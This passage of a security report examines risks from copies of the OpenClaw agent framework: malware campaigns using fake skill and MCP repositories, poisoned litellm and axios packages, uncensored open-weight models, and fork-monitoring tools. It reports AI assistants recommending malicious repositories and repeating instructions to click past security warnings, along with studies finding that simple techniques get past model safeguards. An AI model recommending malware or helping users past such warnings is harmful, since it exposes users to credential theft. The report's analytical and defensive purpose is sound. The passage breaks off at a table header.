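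Dong and colleagues found the ms-swift flaw with InfraScope, a system of AI agents that starts from a known vulnerability. One agent describes how that vulnerability works and which check is missing. Another looks for the same weakness in parts of other programs that do a similar job, and a third tries to confirm each match, if possible by exploiting it in an isolated environment. The researchers gave InfraScope eight known vulnerabilities and 20 projects to search. It reported 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real, but missed 45 others that competing tools found. Across this test and a separate one on OpenClaw, it found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the projects' maintainers have acknowledged 11 of them.

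In the OpenClaw test, InfraScope started from the backtick flaw and found three related ones. It found the third only after the researchers corrected its map of the code. One flaw could let an attacker use an approved script to make the shell load the attacker's commands first. In another, gaps in the Discord voice connection's checks on channels, names and roles could let someone bypass the list of permitted users. All three flaws were in OpenClaw itself. Dong and colleagues did not search its rewrites, so their study supports the possibility that rewrites repeat OpenClaw's flaws but does not show how many do.

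However, the number of programs that could repeat them is growing. Dong and colleagues collected 53 new agent projects from February 2026 and classified 36 as similar to OpenClaw. The developers of those projects have good reason to read OpenClaw's advisories even if they never used its code, because attackers can run the same kind of search as InfraScope. InfraScope searched the 20 projects with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, and needed about 52 million tokens.

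## Malicious copies and poisoned components

Attackers can reach users of agent frameworks by publishing a convincing copy of a trusted project with malware in it, or by corrupting a component that many projects already install. Neither method requires them to look for unfixed flaws.

A malicious copy reaches people who mistake it for the real project. Someone who wants a skill for their agent searches the web, finds the attackers' repository before the real one, and runs the file in it. Checking who owned the repository might have prevented this. A poisoned component can reach even users who install the right project from the right page, because the installer also fetches the packages that the project relies on, often in their newest compatible versions. If attackers have just published a malicious version of one of those packages, these users get it, and so does anyone who installs a fork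 that relies on the same package.

### FakeGit

The largest documented case of fake agent tools is a campaign called FakeGit. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a July report by Island, which makes a web browser for businesses, counts about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in the campaign, under about 6,600 profiles. About 1,400 of the repositories were related to AI, and more than 800 were disguised as skills or MCP servers.

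The attackers either copied a real project or invented one. One of their repositories used the name of awesome-claude-skills, a collection with more than 67,000 stars. The fake had 63 stars and 18 forks, enough to look established at a glance. Another repository belonged to an account whose name differed from a real developer's by one character.

In each case the README had instructions to download a ZIP file and run its contents. Island opened one advertised as containing 263 tools for Databricks, a data platform, and found three files: a one-line launcher, a program that runs scripts, and a malicious script disguised as a text file. The script leads to SmartLoader, which keeps itself running on the computer and fetches StealC, a program that steals passwords and logged-in browser sessions. The ZIP contained no Databricks software, so this "copy" passed on none of the advertised abilities.

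The fake tools also appeared more than 600 times in public registries where people look for skills and MCP servers, such as Glama and LobeHub. Some registries reproduced the attackers' README, including its download link. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had collected them automatically.

The Hacker News took these totals from Island, so its coverage doesn't independently confirm them. It does mention that two other groups, Straiker and Derp.ca, had already described malicious MCP servers that spread the same malware. The developer mrveiss provides further independent evidence in *The one you reported is gone. This one is still up*. In August 2026 mrveiss found a fake copy of book-to-skill, a popular tool that turns PDFs into skills, and its ZIP had the same three parts: a launcher, a script runner and a disguised script. The method is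 therefore well documented. The figure of 7,600 comes only from Island, but others can check it using the company's published full list of repositories and file fingerprints.

### What 14 million downloads mean

Island also measured more than 14 million downloads. That total can include repeat downloads by the same person and requests from security scanners and the attackers' own scripts. Hexnode, a device-management company, cautions that the figure includes automated requests and isn't a count of infections. A person who downloads the ZIP still has to unpack it and start the launcher, and antivirus software may stop it.

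The total also covers only about 200 of the 7,600 repositories, those that offered the malware through GitHub's release pages. Thousands of others kept the ZIP among the project's ordinary files, for which GitHub publishes no download count. The true number of infections is probably far below 14 million, but that figure isn't a strict upper limit.

The download total is even weaker evidence about agent tools. The three repositories for which Island gives individual counts were an HTML parser, a résumé reader and an image generator, with between 69,969 and 149,015 downloads each. There is no separate total for the 800 false skills and MCP servers. The average of roughly 70,000 downloads per measured repository is also high for obscure projects, which is a reason to suspect automated traffic. A count of computers that contacted the attackers' servers would be much better evidence of harm.

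### Agents that find false copies by themselves

An agent can find one of these repositories without anyone giving it a link. Island asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude's web search led it through an MCP marketplace to GitHub, where it looked at one genuine repository and one malicious one. It recommended the genuine one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attackers' instructions, including the advice to click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the malicious repository and refused to recommend it.

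Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT did worse on a request for a free Walmart MCP server. Gemini put a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT called the same one the best place to start.

Island doesn't report how many times it ran each request, so its examples can't be used to calculate failure rates. Asking for something free and unusual may also have led the models to obscure repositories. In the published examples, the models gave the user a link or instructions but didn't install anything. The Hacker News went beyond these examples when it described an agent doing what the attackers wanted "without any intervention from a human user".

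That outcome is still plausible with a framework like OpenClaw, which by default runs commands without asking. If a user asks the agent to find and install a Walmart tool, it could follow the false README and run the malware before any person saw the repository's name. A registry listing makes this more likely, because the agent then finds the same false project in two places.

### False Claude Code and OpenClaw downloads

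Attackers can also exploit interest in a particular program. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that repositories offering the "leaked" program appeared within 24 hours, some of them near the top of Google's results. The archives in these repositories contained Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which sends the attackers' internet traffic through the victim's computer.

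Trend Micro, a security company, searched for repositories that were created within a week of the leak and had related keywords. It found 104 and confirmed malware in two. The other 102 weren't necessarily safe, but many presumably just held the leaked code. After GitHub removed one malicious copy of book-to-skill, mrveiss compared every other repository of the same name with the original and found malware in one and none in the other 90. Both searches found malware in only 1% to 2% of the repositories.

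The group behind the Claude Code lure had been active since February and had used the names of more than 25 products. It labelled some of its archives OpenClaw, Clawdbot, nanobot and NemoClaw, and these all contained the same malware. When GitHub removed a repository, the group opened a new account and tried another name.

The security company Netskope investigated a fake OpenClaw installer, a repository for running OpenClaw in Docker. Another developer had contributed functional code to it, possibly in good faith. Fifteen days after a commit on 7 February, the repository's owner added a folder of malware with the commit message "Update README.md". Throwaway accounts starred and forked the repository. Anyone who inspected it in mid-February would have found working installation scripts and a believable history.

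Other attackers have used the same delay with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found cloned skills to which attackers later added credential-stealing code. One family had 1.7 million downloads, though this count has the same weaknesses as FakeGit's. Inspecting a skill only when it is copied can't catch code added later, and a user whose skills update automatically may receive the malware months after choosing a harmless skill.

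### Forks of malicious copies

Mass copying of this kind predates agent frameworks. Security Boulevard's *GitHub Fights Forks* collected reports from early 2024 about attackers who had used automation for nine months to copy real projects, add malware and publish the results under identical names. Ars Technica put the number of infected repositories in the millions, while the security company Apiiro reported more than 100,000. GitHub removed most of them quickly, but Apiiro estimated that about 1% survived, which amounted to thousands. Some users forked the remaining copies without realising they were spreading malware.

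Forks played a much bigger part in a recent campaign called TrojanPony. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes findings that the security company AIR published on 26 November. Since July, attackers had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills such as ponytail. The account that first published them is gone, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories with the malware, 413 of them forks. It isn't clear how many people these repositories represent. In the same campaign, 50 bots forked a fake version of the game GTA VI.

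Another 20 of the 487 were genuine projects belonging to one developer. The attackers had stolen an access token for the developer's GitHub account and used it to add the malware and a script that sent them more secrets. A malicious copy can thus give attackers the access they need to corrupt software that people already trust.

Automated checks did little to stop it. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, a public directory, with passes from three security audits. Such audits often give different results for the same skill. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub, OpenClaw's extension marketplace. Of the skills that at least one of three scanners flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% by all three.

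### The litellm package

Stolen access also led to the best-documented poisoning of a component used in agents. The component was LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded the latest version of Trivy each time instead of a fixed one, so after attackers compromised Trivy, the malicious version ran inside the build system. The passwords for publishing new releases were stored in the same environment, where the scanner could read them. With those passwords, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI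 without touching LiteLLM's code on GitHub.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers they reached. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that people could have been affected without choosing to install the library, because an agent framework or MCP server may have installed it for them. Even a rewrite of OpenClaw that shares none of its code is exposed if it uses the library. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image specifies exact versions of its components, a practice called pinning.

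The incident reports differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received the user reports.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions of LiteLLM, or about 780 a minute. People normally install the package about 1,700 times a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. This estimate is rough because the normal rate is a weekly average.

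A download is more likely to mean an infection here than in FakeGit, because PyPI reported that the malware ran on installation. However, LiteLLM found version 1.82.7's malicious code only in its gateway server, which people who use only the library might never start. Automated systems also install packages many times a day, often on temporary machines, so 119,000 downloads could mean far fewer victims. But these machines can hold valuable passwords, including those needed to publish other packages.

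### From axios to OpenClaw

A week later, attackers poisoned axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that axios is downloaded 100 million times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. OpenClaw runs on Node.js and can be installed from npm, so the attack could have reached its users.

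The attackers began by contacting the lead maintainer, posing as a company founder, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Re*. They set up a realistic Slack workspace with apparent colleagues and then arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. Installing the supposed update gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the npm account.

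The attackers added one new dependency to axios, a package called plain-crypto-js, which ran a malicious script as soon as npm installed it. They didn't put malware in axios itself. This sequence comes from the maintainer's timeline and Socket's report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attackers publish a harmless version of plain-crypto-js |
| 30 March, 23:59 | They publish the malicious version |
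| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's automated scanner flags it |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish axios 1.14.1, which installs it |
| 31 March, about 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4; users report the attack, and the attackers delete the reports |
| 31 March, 01:38 | Another maintainer raises the alarm and contacts npm |
| 31 March, 03:15 | npm removes both versions of axios |
| 31 March, 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

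Socket's scanner flagged the malware 15 minutes before axios began to install it, but the package stayed on npm for more than three hours afterward. The detection protected Socket's customers but didn't make npm act. Datadog Security Labs explains that the other maintainer couldn't simply shut the attackers out because the stolen account had higher permissions.

The attack reached OpenClaw users in at least two ways. ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* reports that the company's security software detected the malicious code running during OpenClaw installations on Windows and macOS, but it doesn't give the number of machines. Zheng, Tan and Lin also mention infected OpenClaw computers, but they appear to rely on the same detection rather than confirm it independently.

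Socket found the malware bundled into two npm packages based on OpenClaw: @shadanai/openclaw, which is a fork, and @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot. Two other security companies reported the same packages. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* and Satou (2026), in *Cross-Platform Threat*, list four affected versions of the fork, whereas Socket named two.

GitLab and Socket disagree more about blame. GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026), an entry in a database of vulnerable software, says people should consider the fork "entirely malicious". Socket thinks the developers of both packages probably picked up the malware by accident, by building them while the altered version of axios was the newest. Socket's explanation fits the evidence better, because one package contained the altered axios and the other contained the same script as the main attack. A fork can publish a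 new build of an older OpenClaw release, so an accident is possible even though two of the fork's version numbers begin with 2026.3.28, a date before the malware existed.

When npm removed the two malicious versions of axios, new installations of most projects became safe. But a fork that had accidentally bundled the malware would keep installing it until someone removed the fork's own package.

There is no doubt that axios was compromised. The maintainer described the compromise, npm removed the packages, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued a warning, *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026). The scale is less certain. For example, Sonatype says axios has more than 300 million downloads a week, three times Socket's figure.

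### What a list of forks would miss

Monitoring OpenClaw by checking every linked fork on GitHub would miss most of these attacks. An invented MCP server has no upstream. A linked fork would show the real project's name, revealing that it is a copy, so attackers have good reason to upload an unlinked copy instead. Island doesn't report how many of FakeGit's repositories were linked forks, but probably few were. Claude Code's source was not public before the leak, so the repositories supposedly containing it had no official original to link to.

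Searching by name works better for these cases than searching for copied code. The malicious copy of book-to-skill contained only a short README and the ZIP, so a search for copied source code would not have found it. According to mrveiss, GitHub's code search doesn't cover the contents of ZIP files and hadn't indexed the attackers' account because it was too new and too small. However, a search for exact names would miss a copy called "ponytail-improved".

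TrojanPony is the main exception. It has 413 forks, so a fork list is useful, but only to someone who starts from the right repository. If the attackers uploaded the false ponytail as a new project, its forks would be linked to the false version and wouldn't appear among the forks of the real one. Once investigators have identified a malicious repository, they should also check its forks, which can remain after GitHub removes that repository.

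Poisoned components require a different check. LiteLLM's code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so comparing every fork with the upstream would have revealed nothing, and an unmodified fork would have been as exposed as the original. The evidence was in the published packages. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, notes that the malicious versions of axios had no matching release on GitHub and suggests looking for such mismatches. Many small forks probably never publish releases on GitHub, so this check would work best for large projects that do so regularly.

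Waiting before installing new packages also helps, and PyPI recommends setting installers to ignore packages below a certain age, such as three days. Registries withdrew the malicious versions of LiteLLM and axios within three hours, so even a one-day delay would have avoided both. A fork that rarely updates its components gets some of this protection by accident, but it also receives security fixes late. PyPI recommends letting urgent fixes bypass the delay, which some update tools already do. The delay only helps if someone finds the malware in the meantime. A scanner flagged plain-crypto-js within six minutes, but PyPI learned of the LiteLLM attack from users, and if everyone waited three days, fewer users would notice an attack during that time.

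## What uncensored open-weight models show about copying

Nobody seems to have counted how often forks of agent frameworks drop safety features, but two research groups have counted uncensored language models, which comply with most of the harmful requests that ordinary models refuse. Their counts are the best measurements so far of people removing a safety feature from something they copied. The counts also matter for framework forks because these don't include a model, so an attacker who forks OpenClaw still needs one that won't refuse harmful requests.

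People who download a model's weights (its parameters) can often remove its refusals cheaply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers can't withdraw a model once they have released it.

### The 2026 census

The more recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), which covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched the site's models and datasets for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected about 30% of them as false matches, leaving 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety training.

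| Kind of repository | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | Models whose refusals somebody deliberately removed |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | Smaller versions of existing uncensored models |
| Merges | 547 | Combinations of uncensored models with other models |
| Datasets | 178 | Harmful training material |

These are counts of repositories, so one model in five file formats can appear five times. No person checked a sample of GPT-5's labels, and 10a Labs didn't measure how many were wrong. The totals are therefore approximate.

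Uploaders published about 89 original uncensored models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for roughly 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 46% would be about 155 a month, still well above the earlier rate, so the tool probably explains most of the increase but not all.

### Why a model outlasts its first page

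Many original models are too large for a home computer. Compression reduces the memory a model needs by storing each of its numbers less precisely. Most people who compress models are not the ones who remove the refusals. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed models.

Redistribution is also much more concentrated than production. While 61% of producers published a single uncensored model, three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. Another, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 appear in the census. These accounts take models from public pages, so producers don't need to arrange anything with them.

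If Hugging Face removes an uncensored model's original page, compressed versions that others have already published will still work, because each contains a complete set of weights. There may also be a copy in the online library of Ollama, a program for running models locally, which Hugging Face doesn't control. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope.

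The census contains 2.4 compressed versions for every original, but the number varies widely between models. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed versions of them, an average of more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9. Popular models often get several versions, so many obscure ones may have none. Removing the only page for one of those could stop it from spreading if few people had downloaded it.

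10a Labs concludes that removing originals doesn't meaningfully reduce availability. The pattern of copying makes this a reasonable inference, but the census didn't track removed models to see how many remained available. The best example 10a Labs gives is Triangle104, an account with 936 compressed versions that disappeared from Hugging Face after the census. 10a Labs says those versions survive as further copies elsewhere but doesn't give a number. Someone looking for one of them might instead find another redistributor's version of the same original.

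### Why the 2025 count is different

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models in a count published in August 2025, using data from the start of July. The 2026 census has 12,182, excluding datasets. The two studies counted different things, so their similar totals don't show that the number barely grew.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | All models up to July 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
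| Meaning of "uncensored" | Lacks effective safeguards, whether or not it ever had them | Somebody deliberately removed the safeguards |
| Method of sorting | Descriptions and family relationships | GPT-5 classified each repository |
| Check on the results | Harmful prompts to a sample of models | None |
| Uncensored models | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed versions among them | 8,647 (75%) | 8,164 (67%) |

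The definition matters most, because the 2025 count measures how many models without safeguards people can download, while the 2026 census is closer to a count of removals. The most downloaded model on the 2025 list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French company Mistral released without moderation mechanisms, so nobody had to remove its refusals. Counting it is like counting a fork of OpenClaw as weakened because its sandbox is off, when the sandbox is off in OpenClaw too.

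The methods also differ. Lin and colleagues could not practically test every model, because Hugging Face had over 700,000 language models by June 2024 and each would take at least ten minutes to install. Installing them all on one computer, running nonstop, would have taken more than 13 years. They used search terms to narrow the field to 17,104 models, then drew a network linking each model to the models and datasets that went into it. Two people labelled some of the models and datasets, and a program learned from these examples to classify the rest.

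The network helps when a model's description is uninformative. For instance, the page for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention whether the model has safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known to contain harmful material. The program can infer from this that the model is probably uncensored. On the labelled models, the program was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a search of the descriptions for words such as "uncensored". This result may slightly overstate the program's accuracy, since the labels also came from descriptions. An uploader can still mislead the program by omitting or falsifying a model's origins.

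Lin and colleagues then sent 55 harmful prompts to each of 106 models. The models they had classed as uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for the others. Both kinds of model may therefore answer some harmful requests and refuse others.

Only 16.52% of the 11,598 models carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. Lin and colleagues treat the label as a sign that the site had identified a breach of its content policy, and they note that its moderation depended on user reports. Not all of the remaining 83% are breaches that Hugging Face missed, since the list includes general-purpose models like Mistral's. The label is a content warning, so it is a poor indicator of how often a model refuses requests. Labeled models can still be downloaded.

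### Applications, and how many are agents

An uncensored model can only produce text until someone connects it to other software. 10a Labs searched GitHub for that software and found 44,705 candidate repositories, of which 1,643 were applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 37% of these applications were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. Ninety-two were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

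It is unclear how many of the 1,643 are agents, because the categories that 10a Labs discusses describe what an application is for, not whether it can run commands or only chat. If none of the chatbots, document processors or sexual applications are agents, then at most about 680 of the 1,643 (41%) are. The true number could be far lower, because a cybersecurity tool may only answer questions about hacking. It could also be higher, because some chatbots can use tools.

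The count of 1,643 applications also misses people who install an ordinary framework that supports local models, such as OpenClaw, and choose an uncensored one in the settings. This may be the most common way to give an agent an uncensored model, but GitHub has no record of that choice. The framework's own repository would be counted only if it integrated or recommended such a model.

Most of the applications have attracted little attention. Together they have about 11,600 stars and 1,800 forks, a small fraction of OpenClaw's totals. More than a third of the stars belong to 109 applications that use huihui-ai's models.

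10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier found only 14 malicious applications among 229, or 6%, and none of the 14 was a hacking tool. Differences in method may explain part of the increase. Lin and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of particular models, and two people reviewed the results by hand. 10a Labs also searched for types of application, which could turn up more attack tools, and no one checked its classifications by hand. Its definition of malicious was broad and included content that exploits the absence of safeguards.

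The 2026 census describes one developer who built two attack tools on a model from Dolphin, a popular uncensored family, without modifying the model further. 10a Labs found that the malicious part of such tools lies in the instructions, the connections to other tools and the interface. A fork of an agent framework can change all three, so an attacker could combine a modified fork with a ready-made uncensored model without knowing how to alter weights.

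The applications also suggest that convenience matters more than the number of models available. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new uncensored models. 10a Labs links this growth to improvements in Ollama, which can download and start a model with one command. Ollama appears in the introductory pages of 43% of the applications. The explanation is plausible, but AI applications of all kinds may have been multiplying at the time, and the census has no comparison group to rule this out.

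### Family trees and licences

Uploaders on Hugging Face can record which model a new one came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen were direct children, 13 of them compressed versions and five trained further. Only two of the 18, both trained further, had children of their own, yet the tree reached five generations. Across the site, compressed models rarely had descendants, so they help a model reach more users but do little to develop it.

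The trees also show which licence terms disappear as models are modified. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that about 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. Most of these changes were to looser licences. The licence for Google's Gemma models bans some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When children of Gemma models changed licence, they most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules.

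Changing the licence on the page probably doesn't cancel the original terms, because uploaders can't grant rights they don't have. But someone who downloads the child model may never learn about the restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain the licence changes, since many people may just pick a familiar licence from a list. A child model's description was also about half as long as its parent's on average, and around 30% of the derivatives' descriptions contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

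Download records seem at first to contradict the licence findings. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face, whose internal logs let the team count at most one download of a model per user per day. They found that licences allowing open use had lost download share, while licences requiring attribution had gained it. Models with no documented licence rose from 17% of downloads in 2022 and earlier to 31% in 2025.

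Both findings can be correct, because Laufer and colleagues compared each model with its parent, while Longpre and colleagues compared models across years and gave popular ones more weight. Companies may be releasing popular new models on stricter terms while the people who modify those models drop those terms.

Repackaging is also a normal part of using open models. In the download records, three groups that mostly convert models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. One of them, mlx-community, was also the fourth-largest redistributor in the 2026 census, with 218 uncensored models. Uncensored models therefore spread through some of the same accounts as ordinary ones, and acting against those accounts would affect many people who have no interest in uncensored models.

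The family trees, like fork records, omit relationships that nobody recorded. A model uploaded without naming its parent is like an unlinked copy on GitHub. Licence drift is less relevant to OpenClaw because its MIT licence has no restrictions on use that a fork could drop.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

An uncensored model is usually about as capable as the open-weight model it came from, so the gap between open and closed models limits what it can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured that gap at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model on its index of general ability was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public closed model to reach Kimi's score, 64 days before that release. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.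 Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Zhipu AI, the company behind AutoClaw. Earlier, in mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and another open model. It estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

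People may not need an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 to get past its refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. A count of uncensored models leaves out models like these, whose refusals are intact but easy to get around.

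Uncensored open-weight models are a particular problem for forks that receive security fixes late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

However, most uncensored models are much weaker than the open models in these comparisons. About 41% of entries in the 2026 census have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a trillion parameters. Even the 35-billion-parameter model in Liu and Han's coding tests solved far fewer of the difficult tasks than Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for home graphics cards catch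 up with the best models within a year. Someone running an uncensored model on a laptop is therefore probably much more than three months behind.

People without suitable hardware can also pay for access to uncensored models. Venice.ai charges as little as $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its uncensored models. It also commissioned a Dolphin model with 24 billion parameters that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and 10a Labs found 77 GitHub repositories that used that model or the company's service. Customers still depend on a provider, but Venice.ai advertises its lack of refusals.

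### What carries over to framework forks

Copies outnumber original work among both uncensored models and framework forks. Compressed versions of uncensored models outnumber the originals by more than two to one, and only a small minority of the forks in Wu and colleagues' sample had commits of their own. In both cases, a few accounts do a large share of the work. A copy can also outlast its source, as happened with CyberStrikeAI after ThreatBook withdrew the public version.

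But a compressed model, unlike an unchanged fork, can be useful even while the original is available, because it may be the only version that fits on someone's computer. The redistributors are therefore more like companies such as Tencent, whose QClaw made OpenClaw easier to install, than like the owners of most forks. Researchers studying how a dangerous change to a framework might reach many people may learn more from the few accounts that package it for others than from the total number of forks.

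Changes to code are also easier to understand than changes to weights, because people can read code. If somebody deletes the approval prompts from a fork of OpenClaw, a line-by-line comparison with the upstream shows the missing lines, and a programmer can usually work out what they did. Comparing two versions of a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, can show that some have changed, but not which requests the model will now answer.

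Compression makes comparing weights harder still, since it can change nearly every number while leaving the behaviour much the same. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed models answered 68% of the harmful prompts, and their uncompressed versions answered 72%. Researchers generally have to run a model to find out whether it refuses, which takes time and hardware. Even then, a short list of prompts can miss the subject on which a model behaves differently.

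A reviewer reading a fork's code can see that a skill has lost a sentence about asking for confirmation, but not how often an agent will now delete files without asking. The reviewer also can't see which model people use. If a fork makes an uncensored model its default, its files have to name the model or its source, and a reviewer could find that. But if users choose the same model in their own settings, the fork's code can be identical to the upstream's.

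## What automated monitoring of forks can detect

OpenClaw has too many linked forks (87,800) for people to read them all, so any regular check would have to be mostly automatic. A monitoring program could list the forks, compare each one with the upstream repository and alert a person to suspicious changes. Two researchers built such a program to detect malware in 2022. There doesn't seem to be one for missing safety features, which are harder to detect.

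### Fork Sentry

*What the Fork?* (Cao and Dolan-Gavitt, 2022) describes Fork Sentry, a program that searches a GitHub project's forks for malware. Attackers had already forked Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet, under official-looking account names and stolen coins from people who downloaded the altered version. Such forks were hard to find because GitHub's search left out forks unless they had more stars than the original.

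Fork Sentry lists the original project's forks on GitHub, then the forks of those forks. It checks for names that closely resemble the original's, such as "nicehashe", an account that imitated the mining project NiceHash. It then downloads each fork and collects the files that its owner changed on any branch, plus any files attached to releases. It unpacks any archives and keeps the compiled programs for analysis.

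For each program, Fork Sentry computes a fingerprint that should change only slightly when the file does, and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier samples. The antivirus tool ClamAV checks for signatures of known malware, and the tool capa checks for suspicious abilities, which can expose malware that nobody has catalogued. If these checks find something, Fork Sentry posts an alert in the original project's issue tracker so the maintainers can ask GitHub to remove the fork.

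Cao and Dolan-Gavitt scanned 68,879 forks of 35 cryptocurrency projects and found 26 malicious ones. GitHub had taken down seven by the time their paper appeared. All 26 contained hidden cryptocurrency miners, 14 in the project files and 12 in releases. One attacker's forks stayed online from June to November 2021, and that account had earned about $235,000 from mining, although some of the money may not have come from hijacked computers.

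There may have been more than 26 malicious forks. Fork Sentry examined only compiled programs, so it would have missed malicious source code. Its fingerprints also failed to match one lightly modified miner with the original program. Antivirus tools often flag legitimate miners, so the researchers reported a fork only if it showed other signs of malice. They couldn't rule out that some unreported forks were malicious.

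Fork Sentry would have less to analyze in forks of an agent framework. Someone can delete OpenClaw's install check or add a harmful instruction to a skill without adding a compiled program. Its search would also miss most of a campaign like FakeGit, which probably used few linked forks.

### Why most alerts would be false

Malicious forks are rare, which limits what even an accurate detector can do. If the 26 were all the malicious forks in the sample, the base rate (the share of all forks that are malicious) was about 1 in 2,650.

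A detector that catches 99% of malicious forks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag about 26 malicious forks and about 689 of the 68,853 harmless ones. Only 3.6% of the 715 alerts would be for malicious forks. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 119 hours to review them all.

The share of alerts that are correct is cm / (cm + fh), where m is the number of malicious forks, h the number of harmless ones, c the share of malicious forks caught and f the false-positive rate. Catching every malicious fork would barely change this share. For half the alerts to be correct, fh must equal cm, which here means flagging only about 0.04% of harmless forks, or one in 2,700.

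Checking fewer harmless forks also helps. The next table shows results for the same detector on smaller groups of forks. The last two rows use figures from Wu and colleagues' study of skill repositories and hold only if all 26 malicious forks remain after filtering. The fork count in the last row is an upper limit, because that study counted changed branches and one fork can have several.

| Forks checked | Number | Malicious | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
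|---|---|---|---|---|
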